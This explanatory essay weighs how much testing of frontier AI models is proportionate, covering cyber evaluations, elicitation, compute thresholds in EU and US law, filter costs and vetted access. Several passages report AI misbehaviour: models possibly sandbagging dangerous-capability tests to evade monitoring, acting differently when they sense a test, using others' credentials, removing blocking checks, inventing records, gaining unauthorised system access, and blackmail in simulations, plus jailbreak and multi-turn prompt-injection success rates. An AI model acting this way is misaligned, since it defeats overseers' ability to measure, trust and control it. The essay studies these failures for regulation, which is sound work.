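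The United States meanwhile continued to rely on its own restrictions. On 16 November its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Monitors who counted only the chips inside the United States and China would miss these rented chips, so an agreement between the two governments would also need cooperation from the countries that host them.

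## How much testing of an AI model is proportionate?

Counting chips may show that a company has trained a large model, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. European law requires regulators to keep their demands for such tests proportionate, so the European Commission's AI Office can't order every test that might reveal something. The office held workshops with researchers in April 2025 to discuss how much testing it could justify, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The workshops led to the method that Mougan and colleagues published in *Science*, which isn't binding on the office.

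### Suitable, necessary and balanced

European law assesses proportionality in three steps. A measure must be suitable (effective enough for a legitimate aim), necessary (no equally effective alternative is less restrictive) and balanced (its burdens do not clearly outweigh its benefits).

If a regulator wants to know whether a model can help hackers, a chemistry quiz is not a suitable test. If a $1,000 test and a $50,000 test are equally informative, the more expensive one is not necessary. If the worst plausible harm is trivial, a test that forces a company to withdraw its product for three months is not balanced. Courts leave regulators some discretion on these questions when the answers depend on complex technical evidence, as the answers usually do with AI.

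For model tests, effectiveness means how much a test reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues call this the test's informational value and give four criteria for it.

| Criterion | What the test should do | A test that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Reflect real conditions, such as messy systems and missing information | A hacking exercise that points to the faulty code |
| Sensitive | Register meaningful changes in ability | An exercise that every new model solves, or that none does |
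| Specific | Concern a step on the way to the harm in question | General programming questions, as a test for cyberattacks |
| Rigorous | Measure what it claims to measure, and do so reliably | A quiz whose scores change with the order of the answers |

A test can be a burden because it is intrusive or because it uses resources. An intrusive test might demand access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupt the service. The resources include the cost of developing the test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. Sharing tests can greatly reduce the development cost per model. A test that costs $1 million to develop and $10,000 to run costs $510,000 per model if a company uses it on two models, but $30,000 if regulators use it on fifty.

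Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden against the provider's size and discount difficulties the provider caused itself. For example, a company that leaves one week for testing before a launch has a weak complaint about a test that takes three weeks. The allowance for size is harder to defend, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. If a small company can't afford an adequate test, that is a reason to have someone else pay for it rather than weaken it.

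### The trade-off between burden and information

Mougan and colleagues plot each testing method as a curve on a graph of burden against effectiveness. They use a curve rather than a point because testers can run the same method with more samples, more attempts or better tools, which increases the burden and usually reveals more.

Suppose we could score effectiveness from 0 to 100. Method A scores 30 for $1,000 and 35 for $20,000, while method B scores 60 for $20,000. There is no reason to run the $20,000 version of A, because B scores higher for the same money. The $1,000 version of A and the $20,000 version of B both remain reasonable because they lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of tests that no other test can beat on effectiveness without a higher burden.

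The three legal steps correspond to parts of this graph. Suitability sets a minimum score. If that minimum were 40, only B would pass. Necessity excludes everything below the frontier, and balancing means choosing a point from what remains. So the necessity step removes wasteful tests but doesn't determine how much testing is enough.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues apply their method to the case of someone using an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for this: HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym.

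The cheapest test is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), which uses 14 flaws that the organisers of a security competition planted in Nginx, a widely used web server. The model receives the files that contain a flaw, is told what kind of error to cause, and gets up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggers it. It doesn't have to search a large program for the flaw or turn the error into a break-in. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the cost of a complete run ranged from $8.47 for o3-mini, which solved 10 of the 14 tasks, to $327.46 for GPT-4.5, which solved 7.

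BountyBench reflects how security experts work more closely and includes more stages of an attack. Its tasks cover a wider range, so a model is less likely to solve all or none of them. But testers have to set up several systems that work together, and each run needs more computing power.

CyberGym uses over 1,500 real vulnerabilities from major software projects, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Having more tasks makes its scores more precise. If a model solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 26 percentage points with 14 tasks and 2.5 points with 1,500. Mougan and colleagues think CyberGym is probably the most expensive of the three methods, but they give no prices. They conclude that each method has versions on the Pareto frontier, so a regulator could justify any of them in the right circumstances.

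Because HonestCyberEval gives a model so much help, failure on it is more informative than success. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that 95% of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones solve the test. About 55 models then solve it, of which 9.5 are dangerous on average, so success raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 17%. Of the 45 or so that fail, only about 1% are dangerous.

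Screening only works if some models fail. OpenAI's o1-preview had already solved 13 of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks in 2024, so the test can hardly distinguish between today's leading models. Mougan and colleagues accept it as suitable provided there is no early sign of poor sensitivity, and o1-preview's score is such a sign. HonestCyberEval may still be useful for small or specialised models, but a regulator screening the most capable ones needs a harder test.

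Even demanding tests don't cover every risk. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems break into real web applications, move through a simulated company network and adapt to its defences. The paper argues that such exercises should be a core part of assessing frontier models before release. But the test leaves out phishing, attacks through software suppliers and the abuse of cloud accounts, so a model that failed at these tasks could still be useful to a criminal.

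### Testing in tiers

In tiered testing, evaluators first roughly estimate the risk from what they already know, such as the training data, development techniques and expected number of users. They then run a test that takes little effort, such as HonestCyberEval. If the model clearly fails at its tasks, they can stop testing for that hazard.

If the model solves most of the tasks, or the result is ambiguous, the evaluators move to BountyBench. If they still can't estimate the risk with enough confidence, they move to CyberGym or to long exercises in which the model can use tools. They stop when they are confident enough in the estimate, whether it is high or low. The precautionary principle, which is also binding in European law, gives them another reason not to stop sooner.

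The savings depend on how many models the cheap test clears. Suppose the cheap test costs $1,000 per model and the demanding test costs $100,000. If 15 out of 50 models need both, the total is $1.55 million, compared with $5 million for giving all 50 the demanding test. If the cheap test is so easy that every model solves it, all 50 need both tests and the total is $5.05 million, which is more than it would cost to skip the cheap test.

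The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already tiers its evaluations. Mougan and colleagues note that it calls for more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones, and for tests that match how people are expected to use the model. The code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections under that law, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

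### How a cheap test can clear a dangerous model

The argument for stopping early is that a model that can't do an easy task probably can't do a harder one of the same kind. This applies to capability but not to behaviour, because a model that refuses a blunt request for help with a crime may agree to a subtle one. A quick test of behaviour can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is about behavioural tests, which measure a model's tendency to cause harm rather than its abilities.

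Capability tests can also underestimate a model if testers don't get it to do its best, which researchers call poor elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a single attempt will miss that ability 90% of the time, but ten attempts will miss it only about 35% of the time.

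Refusals cause a similar problem. Ristea and Mavroudis found that o1-preview sometimes declined a task and later solved it. A tester who counted each refusal as a failure would have underestimated the model. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of its Astra model. This can overstate what a model can do, but that is usually the safer mistake in a screening test.

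In the example with 100 models, poor elicitation could remove most of the easy test's value. If 40% of the dangerous models failed it instead of 5%, about 8% of the models that failed would be dangerous, barely below the 10% the tester started with.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may do this more consistently than researchers think (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). The company warns in the report that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. The tester would then see the model clearly fail, which is the result that is supposed to justify ending the tests.

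Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer, however. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Anthropic replayed one of its security incidents in a simulation, and its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They may have behaved worse because they thought nothing was at stake. Relying on this would be risky, since a model could mistake a real setting for a simulation. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so such tests can help compare models even when they don't accurately measure how often each one misbehaves.

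Short tests miss failures that appear only in long conversations. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's November paper in which a user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user is targeting vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn has a 33% chance of giving at least one bad reply over twenty turns.

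*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 commercial models against attacks in single prompts and in longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% in conversations, compared with 3.6% and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 therefore looked slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in the single-prompt test but clearly less safe in conversations. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts, so a tester can't predict the conversation result by multiplying the single-prompt result by a fixed factor.

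Simulated conversations can also be too crude to expose a problem that would appear with a more convincing simulated user. *FIGS* (2026), which tests whether assistants flatter users or wrongly agree with them, measured two kinds of failure. When Astra replaced a DeepSeek model as the simulated user, one failure rate rose from 17% to 42% for the DeepSeek assistant, while the rate of sycophancy hardly changed.

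The choice of score matters too. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals as successes, but would fail people who need support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and checking AI graders against human experts. An AI grader may approve an answer because it includes a warning, even if the answer also contains dangerous instructions.

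### Better elicitation, random checks and retesting

Testers can make a cheap test safer to rely on by giving the model more attempts and better tools, and by using a version without its usual refusals. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because developers could probably improve a 10% success rate a lot. Ten tries can cost ten times as much, but that is still a small sum for a test as cheap as HonestCyberEval.

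Weak elicitation may be acceptable while a model is far from dangerous. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that developers can use easier tests as long as they are running the full test properly by the time a model becomes dangerous. This makes sense if abilities grow gradually and the developer leaves a wide margin. A sudden jump between two models could use up the margin before anyone ran the full test.

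Stronger elicitation also creates risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup let the models reach the internet. Ryan reports that Anthropic later suspended many tests that involved internet access. Mougan and colleagues count the burden on the provider and its users, which leaves out the owners of those systems. A fair calculation should include the risk to outsiders, and this may favour a slightly less realistic test in a well-isolated environment.

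Another precaution is to run the demanding test on a random sample of the models that passed the less demanding one. Suppose a regulator has cleared 40 models, two of them wrongly. A random sample of five has a 24% chance of including at least one of the two. Four such samples, each drawn from all 40 models, have a 66% chance. Sampling is therefore slow to find a particular mistake, but each mistake found is a reason to re-examine the other models that passed the same test. It also gives developers less reason to prepare only for the less demanding test.

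Keeping tests secret helps for the same reason. The Commission's draft rules for its own evaluations would let it require a company to turn off logging that could track the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called this proportionate because a company that watched the tests could adapt to them. Requiring a company to turn off logging is more intrusive than an ordinary test, though it costs little.

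There is good evidence that deep tests find problems in models that pass older tests. Anthropic reported that its newer models did much better on tests in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail, but it still found concerning behaviour when it explored a wide range of other simulated workplaces. OpenAI uses AI "auditor agents" that change a task repeatedly in search of misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI turns some of these discoveries into fixed tests, which can check later models for the same problems at lower cost than a new search.

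Automation may make deep testing more affordable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a free tool that holds long simulated conversations with a model, including changes meant to make it harder for the model to recognise them as tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has used an earlier version. But OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so such tools need constant updating.

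Models also need retesting when their settings or uses change. In the Cisco study, conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on, so testers can infer little about one setting from a result in the other. The study recommends a manual review before release if the gap between single-prompt and conversational results exceeds 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that threshold and would move to the next tier under this rule.

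### What testing costs and who can pay

Any government can afford simple automated tests. Running HonestCyberEval on fifty models would cost about $16,000 at the highest price that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded. That is less than 0.2% of the American testing centre's annual budget of $10 million.

Expert trials are much more expensive. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of two exercises in which 32 participants used its newest model on difficult scientific tasks with a 16-hour limit. If everyone worked for the full time, the exercises took 512 hours, which would cost about $100,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, excluding graders' pay. Similar trials for fifty models would cost about $5 million, half the American centre's annual budget, and would cover only part of one hazard.

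The British institute's £66 million would go much further, but it also has to pay for research and developing new tests. The European Commission announced a €9 million tender for technical evaluation in July 2025, according to Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game*. For comparison, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* announces $5 million in grants for research on one subject, how AI affects users' wellbeing. Governments can therefore afford to screen many models but examine only some of them deeply. More money wouldn't let them examine a model they can't get access to.

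Developers have more money, and European law makes them responsible for testing their own models. They can also hire outside evaluators, as several promised to do in a voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access or income may hesitate to publish a damaging result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. If developers instead paid a levy to a public body that chose the evaluators, they would still fund the testing but would not control who did it.

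### No agreed unit for information

The 0-to-100 scale for methods A and B is invented because informational value has no agreed unit. Mougan and colleagues say informational value has several dimensions, and one test may be better than another on some and worse on others. Realism and rigour can conflict. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from one model to a system, and to several systems working together, adds sources of variation to the results. A regulator then has to choose between a precise measurement of an artificial task and a rough measurement of a realistic one.

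The lack of a unit affects every legal step. Regulators can't say exactly where the minimum for suitability lies, when two tests are "equally effective" or how much extra information justifies a given burden. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to report the burden and effectiveness of each new test alongside those of the alternatives. This would help, but the final choice would still require judgement.

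Economists sometimes measure the value of information by the better decisions it makes possible. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise do $50 million of harm, and the developer would fix the danger if it knew. The test is worth $1 million, so spending $200,000 on it is easy to justify. But the 2% is partly what the tester is trying to find out. The test is also worth nothing if no result would change the developer's decision. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's decisions are mostly good, but complains that the company has not made clear how much better its newest model would have had to perform in the biology trials to trigger stricter safeguards.

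Martino Lena argues that deciding when to stop testing is a choice about values, which companies tend to present as a technical detail. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and require developers to explain each choice. The office would not dictate the choices, so two companies could stop testing at very different points and both comply, but it could compare and challenge their reasons.

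## Which models, hazards and users should be covered?

The European Union and three American states decide which AI models their rules cover mainly by how much computing was used to train each model. Developers aim their strictest safeguards at biological, chemical and cyber harm, and they offer some features only to users they have vetted.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeded 10^25 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

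California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines anyone who trains such a model as a "frontier developer", who must publish basic facts about the model on release, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

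A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

New York and Illinois copied both thresholds. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

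| Law | Threshold | Main duties of the largest developers | Time to report an incident | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | "Without undue delay" | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework | 15 days | January 2026 |
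| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | 72 hours | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework and met the related publication duties, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditors can read unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the act, and their pay can't depend on what they find.

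The penalties are also modest. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the European maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $600 million. In California and New York, these fines for missing documents or unreported incidents apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has to report incidents, but it doesn't face that fine if it fails to report one.

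### Why the laws use computing power and revenue

A developer can estimate the computing power it will need before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

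SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, whether the criteria are simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A threshold based on computing power does fairly well on all three. A test of dangerous abilities measures something closer to the risk, but nobody knows the result until the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

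A company's revenue roughly indicates whether it can afford to comply, not whether its models are dangerous. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators then raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The department can now only recommend a new threshold to the legislature.

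A new company can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, so a company with low revenue may still be able to pay for safety work. A threshold based on spending would include such companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is probably a better measure than revenue of what a company can afford, though outsiders may find it harder to check.

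There is a good case for putting heavier duties on fewer developers. Suppose that ten models lie above 10^26 operations and carry 70% of the total risk, while 30 more lie between 10^25 and 10^26 and carry another 20%. The average model carries 7% of the risk in the top group and about 0.7% in the lower group. If a $1 million audit removes the same share of risk from any model, it removes about ten times as much risk per dollar in the top group. But a basic safety report that costs only $10,000 may be worth requiring for all 40 models.

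### Models that the thresholds miss

Computing power is a useful guide to a model's abilities only when developers use similar methods. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's computing threshold. The American government had tested them and found them far more vulnerable to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that is easy to jailbreak isn't necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe, but a regulator can't judge either danger from the amount of computing power used.

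More efficient training can also allow developers to produce a model with a given ability using less computing than the threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, which is below the American threshold, and 7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the European one. Companies would also continue to build larger models, so the law would increasingly cover models that were no longer exceptional. The thresholds also ignore computing used after training, even though some models perform better when they have longer to work on a problem.

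SB 53 counts both the original training and any later modifications toward a model's total computing power, so a modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, roughly the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model, so a small company that makes minor changes to someone else's model seems to escape the duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power.

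The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens of them, can undo a model's safety training. A threshold for modifications based on computing power would miss this, because removing a safeguard takes much less computing power than building the abilities it restrains. A rule could instead apply to any modification that substantially weakens safeguards, though regulators would find this harder to check.

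A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The American definitions don't mention the computing that went into the larger model. Reason Foundation reports that an earlier version of New York's law covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, but the amended law doesn't. Distillation can be a way to avoid safeguards, but the Frontier Model Forum also describes it as a possible safety measure, because a developer could make a small model that is good at medical diagnosis but contains little information about biological weapons.

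California's legislators acknowledged some of these gaps in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. They encouraged developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but did not require it. The state will therefore have the least information about the models it has excluded, which makes it hard to know when to include them.

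### Open-weight models

The same American laws apply to open-weight and closed models above the threshold. But after release, a developer can change a closed model's safeguards, suspend a user's account or withdraw the model, and has no such control over copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A filter on the developer's servers also gives no protection when someone runs the model on their own computer.

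Open-weight models are often only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September. Safeguards on the closed model then delay widespread access by eight months. The delay is much more valuable if people use it to prepare, for example if software companies fix vulnerabilities.

A proportionate rule for open-weight models would therefore require more testing before release, including tests with the safeguards removed. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later if no serious problem appeared. A general ban would be much harder to justify, because many open-weight models pose little danger and they let researchers and small companies work without a large developer's permission.

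### Narrow transparency or wider powers

Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan, defends a narrow approach in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He recommends national transparency rules for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government would test models for national security risks, and a network of private organisations would check developers' safety claims. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules.

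Ball opposes a licensing body for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration. He thinks the risks of AI are too varied for one body to understand, and that companies or opponents of AI could put political pressure on it. His argument about variety is weaker if the body covers only a few hazards in the largest models, as the state laws he praises do. Political pressure would remain a danger, especially if the body could keep a product off the market.

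*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose more about their risks and precautions. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before the law was passed.

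Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the law as a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also expect the choice of which companies to cover to affect the state's policy for years. It is therefore risky to wait for clear evidence before changing the thresholds, since some of the missing evidence concerns companies below the thresholds.

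A committee of the British House of Commons wants broader powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in its November 2026 report *Guardrails for Growth*, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Half of them concern information:

- no legal power to get access to models;
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
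- no compulsory safety assessments before the release of high-risk systems;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The other five are undefined limits on acceptable harm, weak controls on training and internal use, no power to stop unsafe work, too few safeguards for irreversible model releases, and inadequate liability. The committee recommends that ministers decide how much risk society should accept, that the AI Security Institute supply the technical evidence, and that a separate regulator enforce the limits. This would at least clarify who is responsible for each decision. But the new regulator would still have to choose which systems count as "high-risk", and could face the same problems with thresholds as California.

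On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to turn the main recommendations into law.

The choice of regulator also affects how many companies a rule reaches. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security programmes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. It concluded that compulsory government standards would reach every high-risk AI developer but impose the highest costs. Security conditions for selling to the government would reach only companies that wanted its business, and industry certification would rely on developers volunteering.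 Nobody has tried these options on AI developers, so the conclusions are judgements, but they fit the experience of the British institute, which can test only what companies agree to show it.

### Which hazards get the strictest safeguards

The state laws also limit which hazards count as catastrophic. A single incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An attack in which a hacker closely supervises the model throughout may therefore fall outside the definition, even if it does the same damage.

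Harms that build up gradually fall outside it too. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes a survey of 272 experts who considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They estimated that, on current trends, 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with better precautions, five remained above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

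The survey is evidence that the legal list is incomplete, but its numbers need careful interpretation. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the overall chance implied by the experts' answers may be much lower. Unemployment and bioterrorism also need different policies, and a chatbot filter would do little about unemployment.

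Developers' frameworks focus on a similarly short list of hazards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic used this approach in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its activation report said the company had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic was concerned that the model might significantly help people with only basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It deliberately kept the new restrictions on use narrow and initially focused them on biological weapons, which it thought accounted for most of the risk.

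Biological weapons are a strong candidate for strict safeguards because one successful attack could kill huge numbers of people, and vaccines and treatments take a long time to develop. Relatively few users also need detailed help with the most dangerous steps. In cybersecurity, defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers because both need to find a system's weak points. A filter that refused all such questions would protect some systems but leave others unrepaired. This is a reason to restrict advanced cyber features to vetted users instead of removing them, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's advanced cyber features to selected testers.

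Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, but the Frontier Model Forum describes serious limits. Information about pathogens also helps a model with vaccine research, and a model may combine harmless facts to work out what its developers left out. Modest effort may be enough to restore knowledge removed after training. Developers therefore rely heavily on filters that check what users ask and what the model replies.

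### The cost of filtering

Anthropic builds its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates many examples of each kind, and the developers train a separate model on them to recognise forbidden requests and answers. In the version Anthropic described in early 2025, the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model they protect. The share of ordinary conversations in which that model refused to help also rose by 0.38 percentage points. This was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too small an increase to be statistically significant.

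Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, runs a small first check on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. Anthropic reported that this version needed about 1% more computing and refused 0.05% of real traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at the earlier version's rate of 0.38%. The comparison is approximate because these are the company's own results and the two versions faced different traffic. But the extra computing has fallen enough to change which safeguards a developer can reasonably claim are too expensive.

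The savings come from running the expensive check on very little traffic. Suppose the first stage (the screen) costs 1% of the computing needed to run the model and passes 5% of traffic to a second stage that would cost 25% if it examined everything. The total is:

1% + (5% × 25%) = 2.25%

A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its model would pay $22.5 million for this filter, compared with $250 million for running the expensive check on everything. But the filter can miss a harmful request at either stage. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, the filter catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all harmful requests.

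The developer can recover most of this loss by setting the screen to flag more requests. If the screen sends 10% of traffic to the second stage and catches 99% of harmful requests, the whole filter catches about 94% of them, with a computing overhead of 3.5%. False alarms at the first stage do little harm because they only use computing for a second check, which the user never notices.

False alarms at the end of the process are a bigger problem because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful and that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests a day, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 100 false alarms for each harmful request it catches if it catches them all, and about 111 if it catches 90%.

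A flag is therefore very weak evidence that a user has bad intentions. Refusing one answer may be proportionate, but closing the account usually isn't. If people reviewed every flag for two minutes, the work would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers can reduce the work by looking for accounts with several flags, although a biologist may collect many flags by doing her job.

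The average also hides which users are wrongly refused most often. If biology accounts for 1% of harmless requests and nearly all the false alarms, a filter that flags 0.1% of harmless requests flags about 10% of harmless biology questions. A developer could report that 99.9% of harmless requests go through even though its service is almost unusable for some laboratories. Developers should therefore report refusal rates for the most affected professions as well as for all users.

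Developers also don't apply their strictest filters to every hazard because of false alarms. Ten filters that each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of requests would together flag 1%. If each wrong refusal costs a user $1, one of these filters would cost users about $3.7 million a year at 10 million requests a day. That is worthwhile if the filter halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, because it would prevent an expected $5 million in losses a year. It would not be worthwhile for halving a type of fraud that costs $1 million a year, since the filter would save only $500,000.

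### Who gets vetted access

Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate specialists by verifying their identity and relaxing the filters for them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations access to its model Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. Ball lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the participants. When a company fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who could never get access to the model.

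A programme that begins with the largest companies tends to leave out small software firms, regional hospitals and organisations abroad, which may need the help more because they have fewer security staff. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, it excluded foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers. Location is easy to check but is only a rough indicator of whether someone will misuse a model.

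Approved users also still pose some risk. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 organisations, and thieves take over an account at 0.1% of them each year. The developer should expect about one stolen account a year, with most of the filters already off. It therefore needs to keep monitoring approved users and limit each one to the features their work requires. For example, a hospital that wants to check its own network doesn't need access to help with pathogens.

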